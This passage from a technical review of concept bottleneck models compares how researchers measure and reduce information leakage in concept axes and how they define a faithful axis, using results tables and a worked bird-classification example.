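An impurity score covers leakage between concepts but not leakage about the label. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the latter by rewriting their definition as a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

I(ĉ; y | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the true concepts are known. Its estimate is the average loss, on new examples, of a classifier trained to predict the label from the true concepts. A second classifier is trained on both the true and the predicted concepts. If its loss is lower, the predicted concepts contain information about the label that the true concepts don't. For the ravens and crows, the first classifier would have a loss of 1 bit and the second almost zero.

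They tested the method mainly on artificial data, where they could set the amount of leakage. The data had 50 or 200 concepts and 500 to 10,000 examples. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. This can happen when the second classifier has too few examples to learn from its additional inputs and does worse than the first. The method may therefore be better at ranking models by leakage than at measuring the leakage in any one model.

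Other researchers proposed a score in 2025 that does not need the combined classifier. It compares how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

max( 0, ( I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ) / H(y) )

The two measures can disagree. Suppose four equally common species combine black or pale wings with long or short tails, and a "black wing" axis actually measures tail length. The true wing colour and the tail length each give 1 bit about the species, so the simpler measure is 0. But once the true wing colour is known, the axis supplies another bit, so the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is 1 bit. A low score on the simpler measure therefore means little unless the axis also detects its concept.

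### Better detection and less leakage

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) used the simpler score to study how detection and leakage are related. Their model uses the image-text model CLIP and 195 concepts to classify news articles as sport, music, food or technology from a photograph and an abstract. A joint version reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% without a bottleneck.

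They sorted the concepts into three groups by how accurately the model predicted them. The poorly detected concepts leaked significantly more about the task than the other two groups. Pairs of concepts also tended to leak more about each other when task leakage was high. For example, early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had clearly different values for articles about food, music and technology, although it should have been irrelevant to all three. These differences nearly vanished later as the concept error fell and a penalty on leakage took effect.

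This relationship follows partly from the definitions. If the predicted values equalled the true ones, the two amounts of information would be equal and the leakage would be zero. But a score can be correct as a "yes" and still leak, as the raven and crow scores did. Moreau and colleagues instead used graded concept values and measured the size of the errors, so a model could not vary its scores freely above a threshold without increasing its error.

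Models also generated the "true" values in this study. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other models scored how similar each picture and text was to the concept's name. Low leakage therefore means that the bottleneck contains little information beyond those similarity scores. If the scores for "athletic performance" vary between food and music articles for irrelevant reasons, the measure does not count that variation as leakage.

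### Remedies and what they cost

Independent training is the simplest remedy, but it lowers accuracy. The error rate of Koh and colleagues' independent bird model was 4.1 percentage points higher than that of the joint model. The gap depends on how complete the concepts are. When Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the number of bird concepts, models that limit task leakage lost more accuracy than models that do not, which is one reason he argues that some leakage is useful.

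A second option is to round every concept value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before passing it to the label predictor. The raven and the crow then both get a 1, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.91 disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. The model was highly accurate with unrounded values, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. The paper also reports running the concept predictor several times with random units switched off and averaging the results. The averages leaked information unless each prediction was rounded before averaging.

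Rounding each predicted concept to 0 or 1 removes some leaked information, but it also discards real uncertainty about the concept, so a wing that is probably black counts the same as one that is certainly black. Rounding also cannot stop every leak if the label predictor learns from the predicted concepts. For example, if a detector wrongly outputs "no black wing" for most crows, that error would still reveal the species.

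Havasi and colleagues tried to make rounded concepts more accurate. One weakness they address is that most concept predictors treat concepts separately. Suppose a picture of an animal is blurred and the predictor gives both "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5. Treating them as independent gives a 25% chance that the animal has both, which is impossible. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

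p(c | x) = Π p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once the program has chosen "fur", the probability of "scales" can drop to zero. They report more accurate concepts and more effective interventions. The method needs more computation, because the program has to draw many sets of concepts, one concept at a time, and average the resulting answers. Correcting a concept also takes a special procedure, since the correction should change the probabilities of concepts both before and after it in the order.

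Their other addition is a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself and that the label predictor receives together with the concepts. To judge whether a task needs one, they define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. In the task with three positive or negative numbers, two known concepts determine the label half the time and otherwise give no information about it. They therefore supply 0.5 bits of the 1 bit available, so C is about 0.5.

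A side channel makes a bottleneck model more like a CW network. It raises accuracy but weakens the explanation, because part of the answer now depends on unnamed values. Koh and colleagues had warned that it also spoils interventions. If the channel carries information about bone spurs, changing the "bone spur" value does not remove that information from the model. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) likewise count an unrestricted side channel as a source of leakage. Havasi and colleagues reduce the problem by training a small extra network to estimate the unnamed values from the named concepts alone. A user can then get an answer based only on the named concepts, but it is less accurate when C is low.

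Moreau and colleagues instead penalise leakage during training by adding its square to the loss. They estimate the mutual information with smooth curves so that the program can calculate how each weight affects it. They also replace the final weighted sum with a layer that learns a curve for each pair of concept and class. A mention of championships can then count towards "sport" only up to a point. With a weighted sum, training may distort the concept values to produce this effect.

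The table compares their model with an independent model and one that has a side channel only during training. All three are built on the smaller of two CLIP versions. "Leakage" refers to the simpler score described above. The bird test used 15 species.

| Model | News, accuracy | News, leakage | Birds, accuracy | Birds, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
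| Side channel in training | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| Leakage penalty and curves | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news data, the penalty and the curves removed most of the leakage while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the bird data, the model was still 12 points less accurate than the network without a bottleneck, and it leaked only slightly less than the alternatives. With the larger version of CLIP, the independent bird model leaked less than the new model (0.025 against 0.045) but was 13 points less accurate.

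Moreau and colleagues also tested interventions on the news articles. Their model was the only one that kept improving as they replaced more of its concept values with the true ones. The model trained with a side channel got worse, like Koh and colleagues' knee model with the low λ.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training concept units to share as little mutual information as possible, which would also remove the non-linear dependence that CW leaves. They recommend this only for concepts that are independent in reality. Wheels and metal are correlated, so the training would make at least one of the two units represent its concept inaccurately.

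They also propose using leakage as a sign that the list of concepts needs work. Suppose a shop wants to predict which fruit will sell, using the concepts "grapefruit" and "apple". Customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples, so about half of each kind sells and the true concept labels don't help predict sales. If the predicted concept scores work better than the true labels, some visible difference among fruits of the same kind must matter, and an expert could replace the two concepts with "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple". Those would predict sales perfectly, but someone has to work out what extra information the scores contained and then relabel the pictures.

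## The dispute over what a faithful concept axis must do

Researchers disagree about what an axis must do to represent its named concept faithfully. The same axis can meet some researchers' standards and fail others', even when everyone measures it correctly.

### Building a space or probing one

Chen and colleagues object to looking for concepts in a finished network because a concept vector works only if a flat boundary separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Training on scene labels is not designed to produce such a boundary, and even if one exists, pictures of other concepts may also score high along its direction. They prefer to constrain the layer during training, so that they know in advance where each concept should lie.

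A researcher can easily answer part of this objection by testing whether the boundary also separates new pictures. Chen and colleagues accept that a constant term, or reading from a batch-normalised layer, may deal with a space far from the origin. They measured the overlap between concepts in a standard network by comparing pictures rather than the vectors a trained classifier would find, so their measurement does not settle the matter.

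A constraint on geometry also leaves the meaning of each axis open. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by comparing a program m with a user's own reasoning h:

τ( m(x) ) = h( τ(x) )

Here τ translates the program's values into the user's words. The user should get the same result whether they translate the program's answer or translate its inputs and work out the answer themselves. In one example, a program that decides whether a digit is even can be right every time when its "zero" axis detects ones and its "one" axis detects zeros, as long as the next layer uses each axis for what it detects.

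Whitening cannot prevent two axes from swapping names, because they stay uncorrelated either way. Concept whitening (CW) relies on example pictures of each concept to determine which axis represents it, and methods that find a concept vector after training rely on such pictures too. If all the wheel pictures show metal wheels, either approach can therefore produce an axis that represents metal rather than wheels.

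Unnamed axes matter under this definition because two pictures with the same named values in a CW layer can get different answers if their unnamed values differ, so no table of named values describes the network. If an answer depended on 22 yes-or-no concepts alone, there would be 2²² combinations (about 4.2 million) to check against a user's judgement, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 black-or-white pixels. The skin-lesion network depended most on an unnamed axis, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a single axis's full map can carry information about other concepts even when its AUC is high.

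Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CW "does not force the concepts to be learned as an intermediate step", and that explaining every computation would require more constraints and reduce flexibility. A year later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Duke University and the University of Maine, still listed the complete supervised disentanglement of neural networks among ten technical challenges.

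### Whether leakage is always a fault

Some researchers test faithfulness by checking for leakage, which occurs when an axis carries information beyond its named concept. If a "black wing" score also reveals the species, a user cannot work out the model's answer from wing colour alone, and correcting the score can make the answer worse, as it did in Koh and colleagues' knee model.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a ban on leakage makes sense only if the list of concepts is complete. A program cannot reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales", however accurate its other concepts are. The missing information is I(y; x | c), the information about the label y that the picture x contains beyond the true concepts c. Real lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get this information from outside the listed concepts.

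He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part c̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a remainder Rᵢ, and if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain the information that the true concepts leave out. Localisation requires the replaceable part to add as much information about the label as the true concept would.

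To encourage this, the program adds a second label loss during training, which it computes after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. If corrections leave the remainders alone and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

The network cannot change H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, so it can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into R. The formula does not guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected units is simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere.

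He tested this on the bird collection using only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 named ones. The last column shows how many of a model's five largest weights for a species, on average, match those of an independently trained bottleneck.

| Model | Species accuracy | Average concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 47.6% | 0.939 | 4.45 (second training run) |
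| With 500 unnamed units and the extra loss | 73.3% | 0.937 | 4.31 |
| With 500 unnamed units, without the extra loss | – | – | 2.01 |

Corrections also improved the model with unnamed units and the extra loss. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily prevents useful interventions.

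They are weaker evidence that the two models reason alike. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh the five largest, and a unit with a wide range of values can matter more than its weight suggests. The accuracy gain of almost 26 percentage points must come from information that the 22 true concepts don't supply. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. The second point is doubtful, because the independent model's predictions follow entirely from its 22 scores, even though those scores cannot explain the bird's true species.

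The benefit depends on corrections not overwriting the leaked information and on training that includes corrected concepts. Some leaky models trained without corrected concepts hardly improved when he corrected their concepts. They did improve when they used all 112 concepts, though in one case only slightly. In a test with nine of the 85 animal attributes, bottlenecks that held each concept and its leaked information in a single score started out more accurate than the independent model, but lost accuracy as he corrected them. A collection of 717 scene types had only about 20 pictures per type, so he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to keep them from memorising pictures.

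Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leaked information may stop working, or mislead, when the pictures change, but he regards such shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. That may be true, but they are still a problem for a user who has to rely on the concept scores.

Barbiero and colleagues hold that leaked information about the label can be useful if the designer controls it. They consider leaked information about other concepts always undesirable, because a "red" value that also depends on whether a fruit is edible no longer corresponds to "red". Their co-author Espinosa Zarlenga later treated unnamed units as a shared representation that may carry both kinds of information. The two views are compatible if the objection to leakage between concepts applies only to the named part of the representation.

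### Judging the concept predictor alone

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the label predictor out of the definition. A post-hoc bottleneck keeps a trained network f fixed and adds a concept predictor π, usually linear, followed by a label predictor. They call π faithful if, among the predictors available, it minimises the average loss

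E[ L( π(f(x)), c ) ]

over pictures x and true concepts c from the task where the model will work. Performance on the pictures that supplied the concept examples does not count.

One reason to ignore the label is that meaningless concepts can predict it well. If a layer's values vary in only m independent directions, m random weighted sums of those values are almost always enough to recover them, just as m equations determine m unknowns. A label predictor can then undo the random sums and work from the original values. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

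To measure concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained concept predictors on various pictures and labels, then compared a label predictor that learned from the predicted concepts with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

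| Training of the concept predictor | Cosine similarity to reference direction | Concepts right on task pictures | Classes right, learned predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
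| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor's results revealed none of the failures, and the concept accuracy figures can also mislead. In the second row, the directions are right but the thresholds are probably wrong, which would explain why the correct rule still works even though only 70% of the concept answers are correct. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rarely found the concepts in these simple drawings, but a predictor trained on its labels can still score 85% by mostly answering "no", because most concepts are absent from any one picture.

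Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task pictures and turn its error rate ε into a distance:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance, d, is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. It correlated above 0.9 with the actual difference between concept errors on the two sets. In theory, if the concept means the same in both sets, the error on the task is at most the error on the concept pictures plus d/2 and further terms. When the classifier is always right, d/2 is 1, so the limit allows any error rate. The distance is therefore better for comparing collections than for guaranteeing a low error.

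Wrong labels do harm when their errors correlate with the network's features. If a labelling model labels pictures "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept predictor learns to detect water. The condition for faithfulness is that, for every feature, the label error multiplied by the feature's value averages zero. Randomly flipped labels do not strictly meet this condition. With 25% of labels flipped, the best-fitting score is 0.75 for pictures with the concept and 0.25 for those without, so the yes-or-no answers stay the same but the probabilities are wrong.

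Ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with features is also unreliable by itself. Grounding DINO had the weakest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst under the correct rule.

The same experiments show that faithfulness and leakage are different properties. The predictor trained on task pictures made no concept errors, but one leakage score was 0.56 because the learned label predictor used more than the concepts. A second measure, based on mutual information, was 0.004, because the true concepts already determine the class in this task and the predictor's concept scores could add almost no information about it. Whether this faithful predictor "leaks" therefore depends on the measure. Predictors trained on the wrong pictures were unfaithful, yet the first score was zero when they were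 combined with the correct rule, because its definition gives that rule a zero whatever the concept values are.

The definition has two weaknesses. It requires only the best available predictor, which may still be poor. If 10% of birds have red wings and the network's features contain no information about wings, a predictor that always outputs 0.1 minimises the squared error and counts as faithful. The definition also requires only that the concept be predicted, so a predictor may infer wing colour from breast colour if the two always match in the task's pictures.

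### Concepts that do not fit together

A list of concepts can also be incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But going underground shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

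They call a hidden concept frustrating if its relations to two known concepts have signs that conflict with the relation between those two. To find such cases, they compare a bottleneck's concept directions q with the unlabelled directions d that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same network. They measure how similarly two directions affect the label, averaged over pictures near the decision boundary. If Z is this similarity between known concepts r and l, and S is the similarity of each to hidden direction j, there is frustration when

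sign( Z(r, l) ) ≠ sign( S(r, j) · S(l, j) )

Such signs are logically consistent, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another as long as the correlations are not too strong (no stronger than −0.5 if all three correlations are equal). The signs are a problem for someone who knows two of the concepts and reasons as if there were no third.

In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate in both their final predictions and their concept values, and it distorted the correlations between the predicted concepts. An ordinary network did equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the known relations, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

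In a test on photographs, Parisini and colleagues separated gulls from terns. In these birds, white upperparts tend to occur with a gull-like shape. A solid wing pattern also tends to occur with white upperparts, but is less common with a gull-like shape. Frustration between white upperparts and gull-like shape was lower when the model also learned the wing pattern. The direction for "gull-like shape" can therefore depend on which other concepts the model learns.

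The evidence for this is thin. The difference had a p-value of 0.0488 over ten overlapping training sets, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The measure also depends on the ordinary network used to judge effects on the label. If that network were linear, every direction would affect the label in the same way on every picture, so the signs would always agree and the frustration score would be zero whatever the concepts were.

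### A "red wing" axis under three standards

Suppose a classifier has to recognise four equally common species, which combine red or brown wings with long or short tails. Its only named axis is "red wing". Consider four versions of that axis:

- Probe: a direction found in an ordinary network, which gives every red-winged bird 1 and every other bird 0.
- Graded: a whitened axis that, before rescaling, gives red-winged birds 0.97 if their tails are long and 0.91 if they are short, and brown-winged birds 0.03 and 0.09.
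- Sunlight: a whitened axis that detects red wings in sunlight but misses them in shade, where half the photographs of each species were taken.
- Any red: a whitened axis that responds to red anywhere on the bird, in a collection where birds with red wings also have red breasts and no other bird has any red.

| Version | Geometry built in | No leakage | Correct on the task's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
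| Probe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sunlight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any red | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probe fails only because nobody adapted the layer to it. The graded axis gives correct yes-or-no answers and has no correlation with tail length, because the 0.06 difference between long and short tails reverses for brown wings. Yet its four values identify all four species, while true wing colour only narrows the choice to two. The sunlight axis is wrong on a quarter of pictures, but its errors depend on the light and give no further information about the species.

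The last version passes all three tests even though its name is wrong. If someone edited a photograph to turn a red wing brown, the score would stay high because the breast would still be red. Photographs of brown-winged birds with red breasts would also reveal the error. This version would then fail the standard of Schmalwasser and colleagues, but only for a task that included such birds.

Leakage researchers would disagree about moving the tail information from the graded axis to an unnamed unit. The "red wing" value would then reflect only wing colour, and correcting it would leave the tail information unchanged. The classifier could recognise all four species, whereas wing colour alone gives 50% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept this arrangement, but someone who wants the answer to follow from named values would not. A search for frustration would not find the missing concept,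 tail length, because it is uncorrelated with wing colour in this collection.

### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Whether to call an axis "red wing" when it predicts red wings from red breasts is a matter of definition, which no measurement can settle. The name fits if it means that the axis predicts correctly on a given set of pictures, but not if it means that the axis responds to the wing. The same is true of whether an unnamed unit counts as leakage, and whether an axis found after training can be as faithful as one built in: both depend on definitions. Once researchers state which meaning they intend, they can test whether an axis meets it by editing the wing or changing the pictures.

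A fair test of the claim that built-in spaces work better would give CW and a probe the same network and concept pictures. It would then test both on pictures that separate correlated properties and measure how much of each concept remained elsewhere in the layer. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation of localisation can also be tested. If networks use the corrected units because that is simpler, making another route easier should weaken localisation.

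The remaining question is whether leakage makes a model harder to understand. The definition by Barbiero and colleagues suggests a test. Researchers could show people the named concept values for a bird and ask them to predict the model's answer, once for the 48% model and once for the 73% model. Weights and AUCs cannot replace this test because they do not measure what a person can infer from the names.
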